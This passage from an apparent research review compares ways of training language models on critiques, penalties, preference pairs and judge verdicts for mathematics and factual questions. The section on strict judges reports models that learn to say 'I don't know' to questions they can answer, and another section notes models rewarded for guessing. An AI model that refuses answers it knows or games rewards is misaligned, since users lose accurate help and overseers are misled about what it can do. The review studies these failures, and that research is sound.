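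The main experiments used 100,000 WebInstruct questions, with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Writing the teacher's critiques | 41.5% |
| Writing the teacher's own answers | 43.7% |
| Reading critiques and writing refined answers | 46.9% |

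More than half of the lead over the teacher's own answers comes from AMC23, where it amounts to four questions.

Some of the paper's other averages are wrong. In a table of results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average for critique fine-tuning with S1.1-32B as the teacher is listed as 46.9%. The five scores in that row are 71.6, 27.9, 36.6, 55.0 and 20.0, which average 42.2%. Critique-guided distillation with the same teacher scored 49.0%, so its lead is 6.8 points, not the 2.1 the table implies. Another error works in the other direction and favours the new method. The average for an untrained 3-billion-parameter model is listed as 35.4% but should be 39.7%, which reduces the reported gain from 10.7 points to 6.4.

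On AIME24, the trained LLaMA model solved five of the 30 problems at the first attempt, compared with one before training. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 37.8% after training and 36.7% before, so training seems to have made the model more likely to reach solutions it could already find. Its average answer also grew from 477 to 2,110 words, and the extra working may have helped regardless of what the critiques contained.

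### Changing only the critique

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by training three versions of the LLaMA model on about 10,000 problems. The training data for each version had the same questions, student answers and refined answers, but different critiques. The first version's data had critiques of the student's actual answer. The second's always had the same generic text: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The third's had real critiques of unrelated problems. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the average number of problems solved in brackets.

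| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the answer | 55.5% (277.5 of 500) | 31.7% (12.7 of 40) | 12.2% (3.7 of 30) |
| Generic | 54.0% (270 of 500) | 26.7% (10.7 of 40) | 7.8% (2.3 of 30) |
| From an unrelated problem | 53.3% (266.5 of 500) | 18.3% (7.3 of 40) | 6.7% (2 of 30) |

This is close to the most important comparison for refutations, because the generic text also marks the answer as wrong but gives no reason. The specific critiques were better on all three tests, but only by seven or eight problems out of 500, two out of 40, and one or two out of 30. On GSM8K, an easier test, all three versions scored between 85.5% and 85.7%.

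Results varied little between training runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.9 points. But every run was tested on the same questions, so this doesn't show how the versions would compare on others. A lead of two problems out of 40 could easily disappear on a different set. The result is more credible because the specific critiques did better on all three harder tests.

Much of the improvement did not require a reason. The untrained model scored 50.6%, 22.5% and 3.3% on the three tests. The model trained with the generic text therefore achieved about 70% of the total gain on MATH-500 and nearly half on AMC23 and AIME24, presumably because it was learning from the teacher's refined answers.

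The specific critiques may also have done better for reasons other than the refutation. A critique can contain the right steps as well as the reason the old ones failed, as in the nitride example. The specific critiques are also longer than the generic text, which is only two short sentences. The unrelated critiques help to rule out length as the explanation, because they are real critiques and still did worse than the generic text. But they are misleading, so they are not neutral filler. A better control would replace each critique with an equally long check of the right answer.

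The experiment does show that the model uses the critique during training, because it solved about three fewer AMC23 problems after training with unrelated critiques than after training with the generic text.

In a separate comparison, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed the critiques and report a drop of up to 114%. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure presumably means that the score with critiques was 114% higher than without. On AMC23, that would be 15 problems solved with critiques and seven without. Since the untrained model solved nine, training without critiques seems to have made it worse. The comparison with generic text is better for judging the value of a reason, because removing the critique also removes the information that the student's answer is wrong.

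*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern with another method. A small student model rewrites the end of its own solution while reading feedback, which consists of a critique and the reference answer. A teacher model then scores the rewritten part. The changes in average accuracy on six tests were:

| Change to the feedback | Effect on accuracy |
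|---|---|
| Reference answer removed | −0.85 points |
| Critique removed | −5.90 points |
| Both replaced with generic feedback | −1.46 points |

With generic feedback, the student did nearly as well as with the critique and the answer together, so the critique's specific content added about 1.5 points, the same as on MATH-500 in the other study. The 5.90-point drop is weaker evidence for critiques than it looks, because it may come from showing the student a bare answer, which could lead it to jump to the result without repairing its reasoning.

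Some evidence also comes from *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports that training on an expert's critiques teaches agents more than training on the corrected actions alone. The critiques depended more on the expert's privileged information about the task than on detailed instructions for writing them. The training weights the agent's mistaken turns ten times as heavily as its correct ones, so it concentrates on refutations much more than critique fine-tuning does.

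### Approving and refuting critiques

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that a model did worst when trained only on critiques of wrong solutions, which is evidence against refutations being the useful part of critique training. They kept the total at 25,000 examples and varied the share in which the student's answer was right. Average accuracy was 38.6% when all the answers were right, 39.9% when half were right, and 36.8% when all were wrong. Yet another model had rated the refuting critiques as more informative than the approving ones (4.36 against 3.71 out of 5).

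The mixtures also differed in their questions, which weakens the comparison. Questions the student gets wrong are likely to be harder, and the teacher probably makes more mistakes on them. The method does not check the teacher's refined answers, so the examples with refutations may contain more wrong targets.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, found more support for refutations. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that already reasons at length before answering, to write critiques. They kept only critiques that reached the right conclusion, and critiques of wrong solutions also had to give the right answer. Training on 1,000 critiques of wrong solutions raised average accuracy on four tests from 58.5% to 60.8%. Adding 500 approving critiques raised it to 61.7%, but adding between 1,000 and 3,000 gave only 60.2% to 60.8%.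 Critiques of wrong solutions alone therefore produced most of the gain, and the best mixture's lead over the others is small enough that it may be due to chance.

*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) casts further doubt on the role of refutations. The researchers trained models on critiques of solutions to a single problem. Ten models wrote 100 solutions, seven stronger models criticised each one, and the researchers kept 600 of the critiques. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

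| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, as the researchers measured it | 27.3% |
| None, as an independent group measured it | 32.2% |
| 600 right solutions to the same problem | 22.9% |
| 40,900 ordinary examples | 28.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem | 40.2% |
| 600 critiques of solutions to one problem | 42.2% |

The gain is 10 to 15 points, depending on which measurement of the untrained model is better. The training probably brought out abilities the model already had, since it seems unlikely that a model could learn so much mathematics from mistakes on one problem. Solutions to the same problem are very repetitive, which may be why training on 600 of them did harm.

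The critiques did not need to contain many refutations either. On one easy problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own solutions earned 93 points out of 100, so the ten models' solutions were presumably mostly right, since several of those models are stronger. Training on critiques of those solutions still raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 72.4%, and training on critiques for a problem of medium difficulty raised it to 77.0%. The untrained model scored 58.6% in the researchers' test and 64.3% in the independent group's.

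Wang, Nie and colleagues cite experiments in which random or incorrect rewards, which should teach a model nothing, raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores considerably but did not help models from other families. In their own work, the same kind of critique training raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by only 4.2 points. The largest gains from critique fine-tuning all come from Qwen models, so they probably overstate what other models would learn.

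### Effects on following instructions

The two main papers reach different conclusions about whether training a model to write critiques damages its other abilities. Both used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format.

| Model | Before | After learning to write critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in *Critique Fine-Tuning* | 26.6% | 33.5% |
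| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, in Kapusuzoglu and colleagues | 76.9% | 55.6% |

Both results can be right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, so almost any fine-tuning on questions and answers could help. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to between 31.5% and 32.8%, nearly as high as critiques did. The LLaMA model already followed instructions well, so fine-tuning had much more room to lower its score. Even after the drop, it scored far higher than the Qwen model.

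A model trained on critiques may also keep using their format. When a question asked for "True" or "False", one such model ended its answer with "Conclusion: right", as in its training examples. That answer would fail many format checks even if the reasoning was sound. Critique-guided distillation trains on answers in the usual format, and the LLaMA model's score was almost unchanged after this training, at 76.1%.

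Kapusuzoglu and colleagues observed the damage in one instruction-tuned model trained only on critiques, which is not enough to support their conclusion that it is fundamental to training on critiques. Mixing in ordinary answers might prevent it, but may also lower mathematics scores. When Wang, Yue and Chen added 50,000 good ordinary solutions to their critiques, the average mathematics score fell from 57.1% to 54.8%. They did not report instruction following for that mixture.

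The style of the critiques can also lower a model's accuracy. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained their reasoning model on the original GPT-4o critiques, which are short, its accuracy on AIME24 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. Training it instead on long critiques it had written itself raised accuracy to 60.2%.

### Models that critique their own answers

Wang, Yue and Chen found that a model they had trained to write critiques did worse on MATH when it critiqued its own answers. At a low sampling temperature, it scored 78.8% when it answered directly. It scored 77.2% when it solved the problem, critiqued its solution and tried again if it found a mistake, all in one pass, and 77.9% when it critiqued in a separate step with up to eight attempts.

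The model's judgments of its own answers were inconsistent. In one problem, Chandra has four bowls and four glasses in matching colours and wants to know how many bowl-and-glass pairings are possible. The problem gives a blue bowl with a yellow glass as an example, so the colours need not match and the answer is 16. The model accepted its own answer of 1 in one critique and rejected its own answer of 16 in another.

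Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, trained models specifically for this use. The stronger models that wrote the training critiques knew whether each solution was right. If it was wrong, the example continued with a corrected solution. The training set contains only 1,730 examples, about half of them ordinary reasoning without a critique. The loss adds up two kinds of term:

L = −(1/N) × [Σ log P(reasoning, summary | question) + Σ log P(critique, new reasoning, new summary | question, old summary)]

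N is the number of examples. The first sum covers the ordinary examples and the second covers those with critiques. Given a new question, the model writes an answer, critiques a summary of it and revises the answer. It repeats the critique and revision until it approves the answer or reaches a limit of one or three rounds.

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% | 64.3% |
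| Untrained, with a second attempt | 53.7% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary training on the same questions | 53.9% | 71.6% |
| Double-Checker | 61.9% | 75.4% |

These are averages over five tests. According to the abstract, accuracy on AIME rose "from 4.4% to 18.2%", but these numbers are meant to be gains, and the gains in the paper's table range from 4.4 to 14.2 points.

The smaller model's advantage is probably overstated because of one test, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Xu and colleagues measured 20.7% for the untrained model, which is worse than random guessing. Wang, Song and colleagues measured 47.1% for the same model, more than the 44.4% it reached after training as Double-Checker. The untrained model may have failed to finish its answers or to write them in the expected form, in which case the training mostly fixed that problem. Without GPQA, the smaller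 model's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 8.0 points to 4.9.

Scoring the first answers, before any critique, separates the effect of training from that of the extra rounds. On AIME24, the smaller model's first answers were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% after ordinary training. Three rounds of critique raised its accuracy to about 66%, so nearly all of its gain came from writing critiques at test time. The larger model's first answers were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% after ordinary training, and one round of critique added another 2.1 points.

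The extra rounds require more computation. By the third round, the smaller model had written about 24,900 tokens per AIME24 problem, compared with 13,500 for its first answer.

Xu and colleagues found that without the ordinary examples, the smaller model's average fell from 61.9% to 52.8%, which was lower than with ordinary training. This was probably because the model had become worse at answering directly.

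Wang, Song and colleagues train a model on critiques it writes of its own solutions, keeping only critiques that reach the right conclusion. They compare this with training on the same number of the model's own correct solutions, so neither version learns from a stronger model.

| Model | Untrained | Own right solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
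| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

At test time, the models answered without a separate critique. Training on critiques beat training on right solutions by only 0.8 to 2.6 points, but it did so for all four models. This is some of the better evidence that models learn more from critiques than from right answers, because the teacher's knowledge can't explain the advantage. It doesn't isolate the effect of refutations, though, since each critique of a wrong solution also contains a correction.

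In a second stage, Wang, Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a stronger model scoring each piece of reasoning from 0 to 10. Reasoning that marks a correct step as wrong or a wrong step as correct can score at most 2. Training with both this score and a reward for right answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 61.7% to 65.1%. The DeepScaleR model also did better on AIME24 with both rewards than with either alone.

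Researchers are now applying these methods to coding agents. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) compares its own approach with adapted versions of critique fine-tuning and the self-critique method. Its critic receives the pass or fail result for the agent's code, so, as in Double-Checker, it does not have to judge whether the answer is correct.

### Faithfulness, calibration and traps

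Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy. None of the main studies measured faithfulness by planting mistakes in the model's own reasoning or by adding hints, compared the model's confidence with its accuracy, or counted how often the remaining errors were the most tempting wrong answer.

Some of their measurements sound closer to faithfulness than they are. Wang, Song and colleagues report an "effective reflection ratio", based on how often words associated with reflection appear in a response. If response i contains rᵢ such words and aᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ratio is

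Σ aᵢrᵢ / Σ rᵢ

If every response contained the same number of these words, the ratio would equal accuracy. The ratio can therefore rise without any change in how the model uses its reflections.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues show that their trained model attends strongly to the critique when it starts writing a revised answer. This is a reasonable sign that the model uses a critique when given one, but ordinary questions come without one. One of the paper's examples shows that a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. Asked whether a graph can have vertices with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 connections, the model correctly answers "True". In its argument, it joins the three vertices that have one connection each into a triangle, which is impossible because every vertex in a triangle has at least two connections.

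The same paper reports that its model is more "confident" than the alternatives, meaning that its next-token probabilities are more concentrated. This is different from calibration, and concentrating the probabilities could make a model that often makes mistakes worse calibrated. *CritiCal* (2025), which does measure calibration, uses critiques to train models to state suitable confidence. It reports better calibration than when models critique themselves, and on complex reasoning tasks the trained model did better than its teacher, GPT-4o. But these critiques concern confidence, so the result does not show that learning why particular answers are wrong improves calibration.

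The evidence on trap resistance is only suggestive. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues gave their model irrelevant critiques of problems it could solve, such as one that mentioned the quadratic formula in a question about prime numbers. The trained model ignored the critiques and answered correctly, while the untrained model was misled. The paper presents this as a case study of a few problems, and nonsensical advice is much easier to reject than a plausible wrong answer.

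In a more informative experiment, Wang, Song and colleagues gave their models another model's solutions to the 30 AIME24 problems and asked for a critique and a corrected answer for each. Only seven of the solutions were right. The table compares the results with the models' accuracy when they solved the problems from scratch.

| Model | Right when solving from scratch | Right after critiquing the other model's solution |
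|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained on its own critiques | 60.2% | 33.3% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 63.1% | 50.0% |

The untrained model could solve more than half of the 30 problems, but it got only six right after reading a weaker model's solutions. The instructions may explain some of the gap, because a model that only has to judge a solution may not work through the problem itself. Still, wrong solutions seem to mislead these models badly. Training on critiques reduced the effect, but the model trained on its own critiques got only ten right, about eight fewer than it could solve from scratch.

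## Wrong answers shown or penalised without an explanation

Critiques are expensive because a stronger model usually has to write them, while marking an answer as wrong costs almost nothing when a program can check it. Several experiments suggest that a model can often work out what is wrong with an answer without being given an explanation, in which case nobody needs to write one.

### Wrong solutions in the prompt

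Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, gave models eight worked examples before each mathematics task. In one version, each example was a question with a correct solution. A second version added a wrong solution before the correct one, and a third also included an explanation of the mistake between the two.

One example asks for the calories in a box that holds 4 bags of 20 cookies, at 20 calories each. The wrong solution calculates 400 calories per bag, then divides by 4. The explanation is that the solver should have multiplied, and the correct solution gives 1,600. Older, weaker models produced the wrong solutions. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, following the same examples as An and colleagues' corrections.

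The researchers tested seven models: four versions of Cohere's Command, Llama 3 70B, WizardLM and Amazon's Titan Text G1 Express. The questions came from four sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems. The table shows how much better wrong solutions without explanations did, averaged over models and question sets. The last row uses an F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, and the other rows use accuracy.

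| Task | Lead over correct solutions alone | Lead over wrong solutions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a new question | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Correcting a wrong solution | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Judging whether a solution is right | 5.6 points | 6.2 points |

Leaving out the explanations gave a better score in 88% of combinations of model, question set and task. But four of the seven models belong to the Command family, which accounts for most of the effect on new questions. Prompts without explanations scored an average of 2.7 points higher than prompts with them for the Command models, and 0.7 points higher for the other three.

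Wrong solutions make a prompt longer, so the researchers also tried a prompt with fourteen correct examples, which was about as long as the one with eight unexplained mistakes. The prompt with mistakes still gave better results in over 80% of cases, so seeing mistakes seems to help. This control doesn't show why adding explanations made results worse, because the prompt with explanations was even longer.

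The models wrote a reason before giving a verdict on a solution. Four annotators rated 300 of these reasons, 100 for each kind of prompt, as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2). The average rating was 0.68 with only correct solutions in the prompt, 0.98 with unexplained mistakes and 1.01 with explained mistakes. One solution defined x as the number of fish in each aquarium but never calculated it. With only correct solutions in the prompt, the model judged this solution correct and made up a final answer of 14. With unexplained mistakes, the model identified the calculation as unfinished.

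Alazraki and colleagues conclude that models can infer high-quality explanations from right and wrong answers alone, although a score of 0.98 is only "fair" on their scale. Better verdicts also did not come with better reasons. On the question set that the annotators' sample came from, the reasons were equally good after explained and unexplained mistakes, but the verdicts scored 63.8 on average after explained mistakes and 69.4 after unexplained ones.

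### Why training may be different

These experiments changed only the prompt, and the researchers leave fine-tuning to future work. Examples in a prompt mostly bring out abilities a model already has. A capable model that reads the wrong cookie calculation next to the right one can probably spot the difference without help, and an explanation about cookies helps little with a question about fish. The final version of the paper, *No Need for Explanations*, argues that the explanations over-constrain the model. For example, they may draw its attention to eight mistakes it would not have made on the next question.

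In training, the model's parameters change as it learns to predict thousands of explanations. This could teach it to make a check it didn't make before, which may be why very similar explanations helped when An and colleagues trained a model on them. Both results could be right if explanations help a model learn a new task but distract it when it can already do the task. However, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that training on specific critiques had only a small advantage over training on a generic statement that the answer was wrong.

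### Where a penalty sends the probability

A bare penalty gives a model less information than those prompts, because no right answer appears next to the wrong one. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, work out what it does to the scores that the model converts into probabilities. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who studied rationales.) Suppose the model gives an answer that had probability p, and a program marks it as wrong. One training step then changes the scores as follows:

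change for the penalised answer = −η(1 − p)

change for another answer with probability q = +ηq

Here η is the step size, which includes a factor of p in the paper's derivation. The other answers gain in proportion to how probable they already were, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to the bat-and-ball question, and treat each as a single token. The tempting answer, 10 cents, has a probability of 70%. Another wrong answer, $1.00, has 20%, and the right answer has 10%. With η = 1, a single penalty has these effects:

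| Answer | Before | After a penalty on "10 cents" | After a penalty on "$1.00" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents (right) | 10% | 12.7% | 6.9% |
| 10 cents | 70% | 59.4% | 87.6% |
| $1.00 | 20% | 28.0% | 5.6% |

Penalising "10 cents" lowers its probability by 10.6 percentage points, but about 8 of those points go to the other wrong answer, "$1.00". Penalising "$1.00" makes the right answer less likely and "10 cents" more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*, in which most of the probability taken from a penalised answer goes to the most likely remaining answer. The effect is stronger when the penalised answer was already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) makes the same argument for whole sequences in reinforcement learning.

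A refutation contains information that could prevent this. If 10 cents is wrong because the total would be $1.20, the same check rules out $1.00, which would make the total $3.00. A model trained with penalties learns that $1.00 is wrong only after giving that answer and being penalised again.

Penalties still help on average, because the model gives "10 cents" more often than "$1.00". In this example, the right answer gains about 1.2 points per sampled answer. If training could average over every answer the model might give, penalising wrong answers would have the same effect as rewarding right ones, since the probabilities sum to one. In practice, training uses a limited number of samples, and a model with a 10% chance of answering correctly gets all eight attempts wrong 43% of the time. Rewarding right answers then has no effect, but penalties can still make "10 cents" less likely.

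### Preferring one answer to another

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pairs the wrong answer with a right one. The method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and its loss is:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

For the question x, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model's current probability for an answer, π₀ is its probability before this training, and β is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. Here are two for a model trained to prefer "5 cents" to "10 cents":

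| Answer | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents (preferred) | 10% | 38.7% | 8% |
| 10 cents (rejected) | 70% | 33.9% | 7% |
| $1.00 (not in the pair) | 20% | 27.4% | 85% |

With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.12 in both cases, because "5 cents" goes from 1/7 as likely as "10 cents" to 8/7 as likely. In outcome B, however, the preferred answer becomes less likely, and the model nearly always gives an answer that isn't in the training pair.

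Training would lead to outcome A if the three scores could move independently, but a language model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so lowering the score of "10 cents" can also lower that of "5 cents". *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a drop in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement* and finds that it can be severe even after training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred answer. Tempting wrong answers often resemble the right answer, so training on them may be especially prone to this problem.

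*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers also fell on test data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the penalty once a rejected answer is very unlikely, because lowering its probability further teaches the model little and can distort the model's other probabilities.

### Training on penalties alone

Despite these problems, penalties alone can work very well. Zhu, Xia and their co-authors trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each problem. One version learned only from right attempts, another only from wrong ones, and a third from both, using group relative policy optimisation. The table shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

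| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards for right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties for wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

On MATH, penalties alone produced about 95% of the gain from rewards and penalties together, although the model received no right solutions and no explanations. It also solved as many problems in 256 attempts as the untrained model, while training on right attempts alone reduced that number. Zhu and colleagues attribute the reduction to a loss of variety, because rewards concentrate probability on the solutions the model has sampled. Another version, which kept the penalties at full strength and cut the rewards to a tenth, reached 76.6% on MATH at the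 first attempt and 96.7% with 256 attempts.

This is the strongest evidence that a model doesn't need explanations to learn from its mistakes. But before this training, the model could already solve nearly every MATH problem given enough attempts, so penalising wrong answers could almost always shift probability to a right one. A refutation might be more useful on problems where the right answer is very unlikely, since a penalty mostly moves probability to answers that are already likely. The experiments used only Qwen models, and Qwen2.5-Math can improve even with random rewards, so the choice of model matters. Accuracy also declined when training on penalties alone continued for hundreds of steps.

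In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested three models and found that whether penalties helped depended on the model. On a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, penalties alone helped, but less than penalties and rewards together. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using either one alone made the model worse. Penalties alone eventually made Qwen3-8B-Base write garbled text, because they kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Rewards alone taught the same model to guess answers without reasoning first.

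Tang and colleagues also varied which tokens in wrong solutions got the heaviest penalties. The model's output became more varied when they penalised likely tokens more heavily, and less varied when they did the same to unlikely ones. The bat-and-ball example follows the same pattern, where a penalty on "10 cents" spreads the probabilities out and a penalty on "$1.00" concentrates them.

### Finding the step that went wrong

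Penalising a whole solution also penalises its correct steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* when they trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. DPO on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions did no better than ordinary training on right solutions.

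They then looked for the step at which each wrong solution went off course. After each step, they had the model finish the solution several times and estimated its chance of reaching the right answer, Q. The advantage of a step is the change in this chance:

A = Q after the step − Q before the step

Suppose a solution to the bat-and-ball question defines the ball's price as x, states that the bat costs x + $1.00, and then writes x + $1.00 = $1.10. The model might reach the correct answer 80% of the time after the second step but only 5% of the time after the third. The third step's advantage would be −0.75, and the rejected text in the training pair would end with that step.

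Training on these pairs worked as well as ordinary training on eight times as many problems. Training on the model's own correct solutions was already equivalent to doubling the number of problems, so the wrong solutions contributed roughly a further factor of four. The method identifies where a solution fails but not why, which suggests that part of the value of a refutation may come from locating the mistake.

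Mistakes are harder to locate in long reasoning. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed one of Qwen3-14B's solutions as its estimated chance of success fell from 89% to 19%. No single step caused a drop distinguishable from noise. Detecting a change of typical size would have required about 1,600 continuations from each point.

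They therefore look for the first step at which the chance of success has clearly fallen below a set fraction of its starting value. They label that step "reject" and earlier steps "accept", and ignore everything after it. They use these labels to train a small set of extra parameters to score each new step, leaving the original model unchanged. A further stage of training rewards decisions that lead to correct final answers. When a step scores too low, the model discards it and tries again from the same point, with no information about what was wrong. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

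| Model | No rejection | Random rejection | Trained rejection | Text generated with trained rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 1.21 times as much |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 1.40 times as much |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 1.28 times as much |

Random rejection gave no benefit on average, so the gain comes from choosing the right steps to reject, not just from trying again. When Xiong and colleagues labelled every step below the threshold as bad, instead of only the first, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1%. Many of those later steps may be sound in themselves but follow from an earlier mistake, which a good refutation can explain and a label can't.

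### When the judge rejects right answers

Penalising answers also trains the wrong behaviour when the verdicts are wrong. Where no program can check the answers, developers often use another language model as a judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so a model did better by answering only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

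At the default setting, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, and in some runs the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% probability of being right and the cut-off was now 98%.

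The researchers then tested the models on new questions about which country something is in. The table shows how often the trained models said "I don't know" to questions they had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 attempts before training.

| Model | Strict judges | Equally strict random rejections | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 27% | 4% |

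Random rejections did harm by making the models more cautious in general. The judges did about twice as much harm on these questions because they often rejected right answers of this kind.

Very few mistaken verdicts were enough to cause this effect. The training set of 750 questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and Llama could answer 12 of them correctly. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections, set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and left everything else the same. They then counted how many capitals of other former states the models had given correctly before training but refused to give afterwards.

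| Right answers rejected in training | Refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The rewards may explain why four rejections did so much damage to Llama. If the grader also rejected Llama's answers to the five questions Llama got wrong, the grader accepted only 8 of 17 answers about former states, or 47%. Saying "I don't know" to all 17 questions would then have earned slightly more than answering them.

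The models could still produce the right capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the capitals it had refused to name. Its stated uncertainty no longer matched its ability to answer, and neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate, the usual measures, revealed this failure of calibration. A majority vote of five judges did not help either, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

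When a judge instead accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question but showed little sign of the error on new ones. Learning from correct verdicts improved only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. A verdict on one fact gives the model little information about others, but repeated rejections on similar questions can teach it to avoid the whole category.

### Whether a reason would have limited the damage

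The judges in this study gave only a probability that an answer was correct, so we can't tell from its results whether stated reasons would have helped. What follows is conjecture.

Requiring a reason might have prevented some of the mistaken rejections. The judge rated "Rome" as probably right and rejected it only because of the strict cut-off, so it had no error to cite. If developers had discarded every rejection without a valid reason, the model would not have received that penalty. A reason tied to one answer might also make the model less likely to apply a rejection to a whole category.

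But a judge required to give a reason may give a false one, as GPT-4 did when it identified a correct subtraction as the mistake in An and colleagues' data. A false reason such as "a state that no longer exists has no capital" would teach the model to refuse the whole category of questions even more directly than a penalty without an explanation. Training on explanations also doesn't always prevent excessive rejection. Joshi and colleagues' model still rejected most sound answers after training on descriptions of errors.

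The reason would also have to appear in the text the model reads or writes in training, because reinforcement learning of this kind uses only the score. Researchers could test this by adding a reason to each of the twelve mistaken verdicts. One model would get reasons about the particular city, another reasons about former states in general, and a third neutral text of the same length. If the content of the reasons matters, the first model should refuse fewer of the unseen capitals than the second.

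## Plausible wrong options as training material and as a test

A program can grade multiple-choice questions by comparing the chosen option with an answer key, which avoids the mistakes a judge model can make. But a model can earn the reward by guessing, and weak wrong options make guessing easier. Wrong options that the model finds plausible might therefore be better training material. They are also the obvious way to test whether training has made a model harder to mislead.

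### Rewards for guessing

If a model can easily rule out two of a question's four options, it can guess between the other two and get a reward half the time. If it knows the answers to 40% of such questions and guesses on the rest, it gets a reward on 40% + (½ × 60%) = 70% of them, and 30 of every 70 rewards go to guesses.

| Options the model cannot dismiss | Questions rewarded | Share of rewards that go to guesses |
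|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 43% |
| 4 | 55% | 27% |
| 10 | 46% | 13% |

The effect of lucky guesses partly cancels out over many attempts, since the same reasoning earns a reward on some attempts and a penalty on others. Faulty reasoning that reliably leads to the right option does more damage. A model that subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 concludes that the ball costs 10 cents. If the options are 5 cents, $3, $40 and $200, it may pick 5 cents as the closest, and training then reinforces the subtraction. If 10 cents is an option, the model picks it and gets no reward.

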